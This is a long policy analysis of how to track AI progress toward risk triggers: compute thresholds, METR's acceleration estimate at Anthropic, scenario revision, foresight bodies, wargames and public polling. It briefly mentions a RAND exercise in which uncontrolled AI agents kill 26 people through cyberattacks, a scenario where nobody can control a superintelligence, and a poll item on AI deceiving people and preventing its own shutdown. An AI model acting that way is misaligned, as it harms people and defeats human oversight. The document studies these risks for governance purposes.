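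*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), soon revealed a bigger problem with the indicator. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. CFG may still have been right about the largest run, since another developer could have trained a bigger model. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. But if a fairly small run can produce a frontier model, the size of the largest run is a poor guide to what AI can do. CFG had itself warned that computing power and capability do not rise in step.

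Thresholds based on training compute have also become outdated. CFG counted an open-weight model as powerful only if its training took more than 10²⁷ operations. Under that definition, the driver would still be marked "no" even if anyone could download a model as capable as most of the 2026 Claude models. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the higher figure could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

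The disclosure also affects plans that rely on counting chips. In the forum post, backslashN worries that Plan A's inspectors would watch the large clusters while smaller, unmonitored ones became sufficient for dangerous AI. The figures don't establish that this has happened, since a company with Anthropic's research methods can do more with the same chips than most others could. But they are a good reason to check how much time Plan A's schedule allows.

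Benchmarks age faster still. Sarma and colleagues find that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes this happening to METR's test of software tasks, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released within weeks reached about 12 hours, but the test had so few longer tasks that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. RAND's first trigger is two weeks of full-time work, or about 80 hours, so this test could not have shown reliably when AI reached it.

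A measure can also fail because people change their behaviour. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the sample in its follow-up study lacked many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the keenest AI users. METR therefore thinks its new estimate of the productivity gain is probably too low, and expects the problem to worsen as AI improves.

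Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, private test sets and several imperfect indicators rather than one definitive measure. Maintainers should also run a new indicator alongside the old one for a while to distinguish changes in AI from changes in how it is measured. Kaplan discusses one candidate indicator, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a laboratory could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

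### Deciding whether AI has reached a trigger

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

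This sounds close to several of the thresholds that a map might use, but they refer to different things:

| Source | Quantity | Level |
|---|---|---|
| CFG's driver | Speed of the whole AI research and development process | 3 times |
| Trigger from Sarma and colleagues | Share of AI research that AI automates | 50 per cent |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Overall progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2 times |
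| METR's estimate | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

A rough calculation shows how far apart they can be. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, from which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms, more computing power and more data. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. If it is 70 per cent, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, by a factor *a*, then:

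0.7*a* + 0.3 = 1.7, so *a* = 2

Because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and the easiest ideas run out first, Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI must be speeding up research work by far more than it speeds up overall progress. For instance, if algorithmic progress grew only as the square root of research work, the work would have to go four times as fast to double progress. CFG's threefold threshold falls between these two figures, so AI has not reached it if "research and development" means progress in algorithms, but has passed it if it means the work that researchers do.

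The measured speed-up also depends on the comparison period. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of AI capabilities accelerated by 90 per cent around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to rise. Compared with the years before that, the pace of progress had almost doubled without AI doing most of the research. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring that the speed-up be plausibly due to AI, but somebody still has to judge the cause.

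METR's estimate is also uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Whether a trigger set at exactly 2 is met would therefore depend on choices that reasonable analysts make differently. Map-makers could require a review when the central estimate passes, say, 1.5, and a stronger response when the low end of the range also passes that figure.

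Anthropic's decision is an example of a company judging its own trigger. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

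On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

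Including expectations gives earlier warning, which is valuable if a response takes years. But nobody outside a company can check its expectations, so it could declare the threshold met early or late to suit itself. A map could reduce this problem by recording observed and expected triggers separately, with a date by which each expectation should come true.

Outsiders can't easily check the observations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Anyone maintaining the map from public models alone could have concluded that little had changed.

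### Revising dates and retiring scenarios

*AI 2027* has publicly revised its dates several times. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. When the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their original scenario.

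This is good practice, because readers can see the old date, the new one and the evidence behind the change. It also shows the risk of building a plan around the latest figure, which moved later by about three years and then most of the way back within about a year. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited practical importance. That seems wrong for anyone negotiating a treaty, since the talks alone could take three years.

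Climate researchers have replaced whole families of scenarios several times. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published six scenarios in 1992 and replaced them with 40 in 2000. Researchers introduced a set of four in about 2011 and the five shared socioeconomic pathways later that decade. Each replacement took account of new data and questions, but scientists kept using the old families for years so they could compare results.

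The highest-emission case shows what can go wrong. In one version, coal use grew about fivefold by 2100. Its creators attached no probability to it, yet many studies presented it as what would happen without climate policy. Critics argued that this made an extreme case look normal. Defenders replied that total emissions had so far stayed close to its path, and that researchers need an extreme case to study how the climate responds to strong warming. In the mid-2020s, designers dropped it from the newest set as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

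It isn't clear whether the case was always unlikely or became unlikely because governments and engineers acted. If its creators had published a probability in 2011, people could now examine how and why that estimate changed. Maintainers of an AI map should give a reason whenever they remove a catastrophe from it, because "we prevented it" and "it was never likely" support opposite conclusions about whether to keep the policies meant to prevent it.

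### Who keeps long-range maps now

The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 as a temporary body and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from across the parties. The government sends parliament a report on the future once each electoral term, and the committee responds. A UN policy brief by Maharjan (2025) cites Finland, which also has a Government Foresight Group, as an example of building foresight into national planning.

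Singapore's officials adopted scenario planning with help from Shell and have produced national scenarios every few years since the 1990s. The government founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 and later moved it into the Prime Minister's Office, close to the people who make decisions.

The US National Intelligence Council published its first *Global Trends* report in 1997 and issued a new one about every four years. The seventh, in 2021, described five scenarios for 2040. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the reports. Her office said a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Whether or not the accusation was fair, an official who disliked the work could end a series that had lasted almost three decades.

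The United Nations mostly helps others think about the future. According to Maharjan, its Futures Lab recommends tools such as backcasting, scenarios and "wind tunnel testing", which means checking how a policy would fare in several possible futures. Rwanda scanned for emerging changes while writing its development plan, and Mauritius built scenarios for 2025. Each exercise informs one plan and leaves no shared map for anyone to update. In 2025 the General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI that reports every year but has no power to inspect companies.

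Finland's committee has probably lasted partly because it belongs to parliament, so no minister can close it alone. Singapore's centre has survived inside the executive, but the same party has governed the country since 1959, and an international body could not count on such continuity. Three national cases are too few to be conclusive, and none of these bodies has had to keep an official list of futures to avoid. A body that told a powerful government its favourite policy led to a future on that list would face more pressure than Finland's committee has.

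The map might last longer if several institutions shared the work. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and want universities, governments, civil society and international partnerships to share the work of checking forecasts. The IPCC divided its work in a similar way in 2006, when it left researchers to write new scenarios and kept the job of assessing them. For AI, one body could measure the signposts, another could revise the scenarios, and governments could decide how to respond. If the people who decide whether a trigger has been met also have to pay for the response, they have a reason to say it hasn't.

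### What international monitoring would add

The METR assessment suggests why Faggella's proposed international monitoring would help. METR examined one company, by invitation, and the company controlled what METR published. Inspectors with a legal right of entry could apply the same definitions to every major developer without relying on the developers' goodwill.

Inspectors could also monitor human enhancement, which RAND's list and CFG's numbers leave out. For instance, they could count implant operations meant to enhance healthy people or track clinics that offer edited embryos. These would be new signposts for the branches in which enhanced people gain power.

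Faggella expects technologically strong countries and companies to resist such a body or to seek permanent seats on it. In the Emerj essay he adds that once some companies see that regulation is inevitable, they will embrace it early to gain an advantage over competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could be an example. The company proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how laboratories divide their computing power. It also plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. Anthropic may not be acting only out of self-interest, since McCandlish expects the lower training threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

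Any such body would need proxies that it can change. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its list of controlled chemicals in an annex that members can amend more easily than the treaty itself, but even this can be slow. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type missing from the list. Members agreed in November 2019 to add these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Anthropic cut its recommended training threshold tenfold in less time than that. An AI treaty would need a technical committee that could change a proxy within weeks, with governments able to overrule it afterwards.

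Inspection would also create a risk. If Anthropic was right that its redacted evidence could help competitors advance, inspectors who collected such evidence from every laboratory would hold a guide to building more powerful AI faster. The body could keep the underlying data secret and publish whether AI had reached each trigger and how confident its inspectors were. States outside the body would then have to trust the inspectors, and would be more likely to if their own nationals had taken part in the inspections.

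## Getting leaders to take part and to use the map

Ministers can ignore a monitoring body's report that AI has reached a trigger. Governments often pay for scenarios and exercises and then do little with the results. In October 2016 about 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local emergency planning took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The exercise produced 22 recommendations. The official inquiry into Covid-19 found that the government had completed only eight of them by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union.

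The other 14 might not have helped much, because the exercise concerned flu and planners had given little thought to other diseases. But hundreds of officials had seen the weaknesses for themselves, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Leaders who take part in an exercise may still not act on it afterwards.

### Wack's explanation

Pierre Wack, the Shell planner, argued that managers act on a picture of the world they have built up over their careers. A scenario that doesn't change this picture won't change what they do, however good the research behind it. Shell's 1971 scenarios had this fault. They combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, and the managers couldn't see what to do differently.

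In 1972 Wack's team concentrated on a single belief, that oil would stay cheap and plentiful, and worked out what would have to happen for it to be true. Companies would have to find enormous new oilfields. Producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even when they had no use for the money. And no war or accident could interrupt supply. Wack called these conditions miracles. Managers who still wanted to plan for cheap oil had to explain why they expected all three.

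Planners could do the same with a minister who believes governments can safely wait to regulate AI until it causes serious harm. This would work only if the harm were visible, small enough to recover from, and early enough to leave time for a law. The minister could check the last condition against how long earlier laws and treaties took.

It is hard to tell whether the scenarios made Shell more money. Admirers point out that Shell rose from among the weaker big oil companies before 1973 to among the strongest a decade later, and its planners said it cut back on new refineries sooner than its competitors. But the companies differed in many other ways, including how much of their oil came from countries that took over the oilfields.

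Expecting oil to become expensive could also lose a company money. In 1973 Shell bought half of General Atomic, an American maker of nuclear reactors, whose customers soon cancelled their orders. The scenarios may have had nothing to do with that purchase, but anyone who credits them with keeping Shell from building refineries should also consider whether they encouraged it to invest in reactors.

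Wack may still be right about how managers change their minds, because his explanation doesn't depend on Shell's profits. It suggests checking whether participants in newer exercises think or act differently afterwards.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the competition to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024.

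Players form at least four teams, typically two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

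The games often went badly. Companies raced, governments reacted late, and teams that were losing sometimes attacked the leader. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement secretly. Facilitators almost always asked the team about to deploy such a system whether it wanted to wait for safety reasons, and no team ever did. Better outcomes usually required teams to build trust early and agree on treaties with strong verification.

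This is weak evidence about how real governments would behave, because the designers built some of the patterns into the game, such as companies outpacing any government that did not regulate or plan ahead. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what each action achieved and co-wrote the study. They completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

Few of the players were leaders. Five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Of the other 38, half were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, seven were for think tanks or charities, and four were for AI companies. The list has no category for governments. Some sessions do reach people with government experience. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one in Paris with 12 former officials,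 academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. They say players come to see rapid change as possible, become humbler about their own plans and take cybersecurity more seriously. They describe these as facilitators' impressions, and wrote that a study with surveys and interviews was under way. No published evaluation appears to have followed, so there is no good evidence yet of how many players changed their minds or for how long. In *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points*, van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues tried to measure this kind of effect for climate policy, using a role-play with knowledgeable participants. They note that research on the effects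 of such games is still limited.

### Exercises with officials

RAND runs a much shorter exercise called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now claims hundreds of simulations. Each run takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed.

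*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a crisis scenario with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials. The scenario starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls.

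Participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to stop it from spreading. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a faster way to trace such attacks and a plan for shutting down some systems without shutting down all of them. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

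In another scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already done so. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants in six runs of the scenario disagreed about how to respond. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while those most worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Considering the same future did not bring participants to agree on a response, but it did show that they were divided over which danger worried them more.

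Other RAND exercises produced more specific requests. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) simulated a crisis about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 participants, whose top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis and that governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

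These findings are useful for the first few years of a map. But a list of capabilities that officials say they want during an exercise doesn't show whether anyone later funded them. An exercise about a crisis set next year also focuses officials on emergency powers, and they can finish it without discussing what kind of future they would prefer.

Canada's central government helped to run its own exercise. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five scenarios for 2030 that the organisers gave them:

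- AI stops improving, but people keep adopting it.
- AI becomes very capable without reaching AGI, and society depends on it heavily.
- Two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control a superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", such as the ability to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence, which governments would need mainly in one. They advise governments to start on both as soon as possible, because a bet that takes years to prepare would be ready too late if work began only when the scenario arrived. The advice on timing is sensible, but the combined list has about 30 items, and ministers would still have to decide which should come first.

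The right officials attended the workshop, but it was not tied to a particular decision. Cass-Beggs and da Mota offer their account as a starting point for discussion, so no minister had a deadline for responding. They also warn that AGI might be one or two years away, yet their report did not appear until 2026, at least nine months after the workshop.

### Scenarios between opponents

To draw up a map together, people from several nations have to work with others they distrust. The best-known precedent comes from South Africa. In 1991 and 1992, when apartheid was ending and nobody knew what would replace it, 22 people met for three-day workshops at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch, to consider how the country might change over the next ten years. The group included members of the African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition movements, trade unionists, academics and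 white business people. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, ran the workshops.

Participants were not allowed to reject a story because they disliked it. They could ask only why something would happen and what would happen next. Kahane recalls that a member of the Pan Africanist Congress, a rival of the ANC, described its armed wing winning power with Chinese help. As soon as he told the story aloud he saw that it was not believable, and he dropped it. The group started with about 30 stories and finished with four:

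- In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a real settlement and conflict continues.
- In "Lame Duck", a settlement produces a weak government that cannot decide anything.
- In "Icarus", a popular new government spends far more than it can afford and the economy crashes.
- In "Flight of the Flamingos", the country improves slowly, with everyone rising together.

The group openly preferred the last of these, published all four in a newspaper supplement and presented them to the main political parties. "Icarus" was probably the most influential, because it warned the ANC about a policy that many of its supporters wanted, and ANC economists had helped to write the scenario. Two of those economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and central bank governor. Both referred to the scenarios years afterwards, and the ANC government kept tight control of public spending.

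It's hard to tell how much of this came from Mont Fleur. The Soviet Union collapsed during the workshops, foreign investors were pressing the ANC to change its economic policy, and South African companies had run their own scenario exercises. Manuel said that the line from Mont Fleur to later policy was not straight. The policy also had serious critics, since growth fell short of the government's target and unemployment rose. Mont Fleur can reasonably be credited with getting some future ministers to think through a danger in advance, and with giving opponents a shared vocabulary. It did not end apartheid, and nobody can show that it led South Africa to the right economic policy.

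A similar process achieved much less at first. In 1997 and 1998 Kahane helped about 40 Colombians write scenarios for a country at war with several guerrilla groups. The project, Destino Colombia, included politicians, business people, trade unionists, academics and members of armed groups. The guerrillas joined by telephone because they could not attend safely. In the four scenarios, the country drifts, negotiates peace, elects a government that restores order by force, or rebuilds itself through cooperation among its citizens. Participants did not agree on one to pursue, and the war got worse. Peace talks with the largest guerrilla group, the FARC, collapsed in 2002, and voters elected a president who promised to defeat it.

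Juan Manuel Santos, who had helped to start Destino Colombia, became president in 2010 and signed a peace agreement with the FARC in 2016. He has called the scenarios an important step towards the agreement. But he had also been defence minister during a major campaign against the FARC, and the FARC's battlefield losses probably did more than the scenarios to persuade it to negotiate.

The South Africans had an advantage because their leaders were already negotiating or about to, and several participants were close to gaining power. Colombia's participants had no comparable process to contribute to. In both countries, whatever influence the scenarios had came through a few people who later held high office. That is a reason to invite people who might be ministers in ten years as well as current ministers.

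Rival AI powers are a harder case than either. South Africans of every party expected to go on living in one country, whereas the United States and China might each hope to win alone. In Intelligence Rising, a team that expected to lose everything was likely to attack before its rival could deploy the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a successful agreement would often have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. A shared map would probably need the same guarantee before either power agreed to discuss it, so neither could mark the other's survival as a future to avoid.

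### What strong and weak actors want

Faggella expects stronger countries and companies to resist international governance, except for some companies that join early to gain an advantage. In the Emerj essay, he also predicts that weaker countries and companies will call for governance, slower progress and a share of the research, while stronger ones will favour faster development and keep the most advanced research at home.

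Governments fit this pattern only roughly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, but so did Britain, and China signed. That July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. China is strong in AI but behind the United States, so it could gain from rules that slow the leader and from hosting the body that writes them. A country's position in the race may therefore predict its behaviour better than its strength alone.

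Weaker countries may ask for AI governance but be unable to bring it about. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had little effect on the outcome. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers will not cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers can join later. A few of these governments have more influence than one would expect from their AI companies. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

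Events in 2026 were a better test of what Faggella says about companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Faggella treats each company as a single actor, so his prediction doesn't account for staff who ask a government to restrain their own industry. Many signers probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

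In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He set out detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the September call, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves.

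An invented example shows why a leading company might accept the wait. Suppose an American company needs 180 days to build each new generation of AI and must then wait another 75. A competitor that is 180 days behind, works at the same speed and follows the same rule stays 180 days behind. A foreign competitor that starts equally far behind but doesn't have to wait is 105 days behind after one generation, 30 days behind after two, and ahead after three. The leader would therefore keep its lead only if the rule also covered foreign companies. This doesn't show what Amodei's motives are, because someone who cared only about safety would also want the rule to cover everyone.

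The details of a law are better evidence than the motives of whoever proposes it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, which gives some support to the charge of capture. The November proposals support that charge less, because a government that could block training would use that power first on companies like Anthropic.

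Faggella was right that some strong companies would come forward early and that others close to power would resist. He seems less right about why, since advantage alone doesn't explain the evidence. A shared map should record who proposed each rule and who would lose from it. Smaller companies and weaker countries should also have a say before the strong ones settle the terms.

### Designing a map that leaders will use

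Nobody has compared governments that used different kinds of map, so any advice on designing one has to rely on a few cases. Controlled experiments have mostly tested individual judgement rather than how governments use maps.

The cases support involving leaders early. ANC economists could hardly dismiss "Icarus" as hostile propaganda because they had helped write it, whereas the officials in Ottawa discussed scenarios somebody else had prepared. The risk is that leaders who help write scenarios will leave out the ones that embarrass them. Mont Fleur reduced this risk by including opponents, and a map of intelligence could do the same by having Chinese and American officials draft each other's worst cases.

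Leaders also need a specific decision to make, which a general discussion of the year 2100 doesn't give them. Members of Congress considering Amodei's waiting period, for example, could ask in which scenarios waiting 90 days instead of 60 would change the result. If they find none, they can stop debating which to choose. If the extra month matters only when evaluators find a fault late, they might do better to fund faster evaluation.

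Finally, someone has to be responsible for the results after the exercise ends. After Exercise Cygnus, officials moved to other work and most of the recommendations stayed unfinished. Whoever is responsible for a map could assign each recommendation to a named official with a deadline, and report to parliament every year on what that official had done. They would also have to repeat the exercise with each new government, and a country that votes every four years will hold 50 elections in the 200 years the map covers. In Intelligence Rising, a change of party in the White House often broke agreements that earlier players had taken several turns to build. RAND's two-hour format is short enough to repeat with every incoming cabinet.

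## Involving the public and speaking for future people

Ministers and officials are a tiny fraction of the people who would live with decisions based on a scenario map. Faggella hopes nations will steer by a democratic process, and other writers on AI say the biggest decisions need public "buy-in". The term covers three different aims. A government might want to learn what people prefer. It might want legitimacy, meaning that even people who dislike a decision accept that the right body made it fairly. Or it might want to win support for a decision it has already made.

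| Aim | When it matters | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | Before anyone has fixed the options | Representative surveys, deliberative polls, workshops, contests |
| Giving a decision legitimacy | When a body with authority decides | Parliamentary votes, referendums, citizens' assemblies that a government has promised to answer |
| Winning support | After the decision | Information campaigns, open letters, endorsements |

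Problems start when organisers pursue one aim and claim another. A company that asks 500 people how its product should behave may learn a lot, but those people have not authorised the product. A government that consults people after deciding will learn little, and may lose the public's trust when people find out.

### What surveys find

Surveys are the cheapest way to learn what a whole population thinks. Most of the recent ones on AI are American, and their results on the pace of its development are similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent held that view, 19 per cent were content with the pace, 2 per cent wanted it to be faster and 16 per cent were not sure. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent chose "too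 quickly", about a quarter "about right" and 8 per cent "too slowly".

Answers vary more when pollsters ask what should happen next. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a poll from summer 2025, 67 per cent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. 30 per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. The polls are a year apart and describe the technology differently, but the choice of options probably explains much of the gap between 67 and 30 per cent. Many people who would support a pause seem to prefer a slowdown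 when a poll offers one.

Adding arguments to a question may change the answers less. In 2023 the polling company YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 58 per cent with no context, 61 per cent when the question included the case for a pause, and 60 per cent when it included both sides.

Poll respondents may also understand "AI" differently. secondraven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated a poll with 500 American adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they did not all have the same "AI" in mind. This may explain why Americans split almost evenly when one pollster asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", while another finds far more concern than excitement about AI in general.

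Pollsters have to explain superintelligence before they can ask about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released that October. Respondents first read about AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and could bring enormous benefits and extreme risks. Of those surveyed, 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business or as fast as possible, and 16 per cent were somewhere in between.

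The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The figure apparently comes from a question on which 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. But people can dislike it and still want fast development, and the 16 per cent in the same survey suggest that quite a few do.

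Among respondents who scored high on a quiz about what AI can do, 72 per cent wanted a ban or proof of safety first, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. This is only weak evidence against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance, because the quiz favoured people who had already heard warnings about AI. It asked whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown.

These surveys cover little beyond the next decade or two, and nothing about enhanced humans. Pew did ask about enhancement in 2021, when 56 per cent of Americans thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society and 13 per cent thought it would be good.

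### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly gives a small group, chosen partly by lottery, time to hear from experts, argue and agree on recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies. Of those who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days in November 2025. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the population.

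The 177 volunteers were about 2.5 per cent of the people invited. They were more likely than other respondents to have a degree (49 per cent against 44) and less likely to be firmly on the right (7 per cent against 11). The weighted lottery partly corrected these differences, but it couldn't correct for the fact that the volunteers were interested enough in AI to give up two weekends.

Members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. The organisers offer the proposals as a basis for debate, so politicians are free to ignore them. Members also viewed AI more favourably by the end. Good arguments or spending four days at an AI research centre may have persuaded them, but nobody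 can tell which without a comparison group, although members rated the organisers as highly neutral.

Deliberative polls use larger samples. Organisers survey people, give them balanced information and a chance to question experts, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and survey them again. This measures informed opinion without requiring the group to agree. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups so the researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion.

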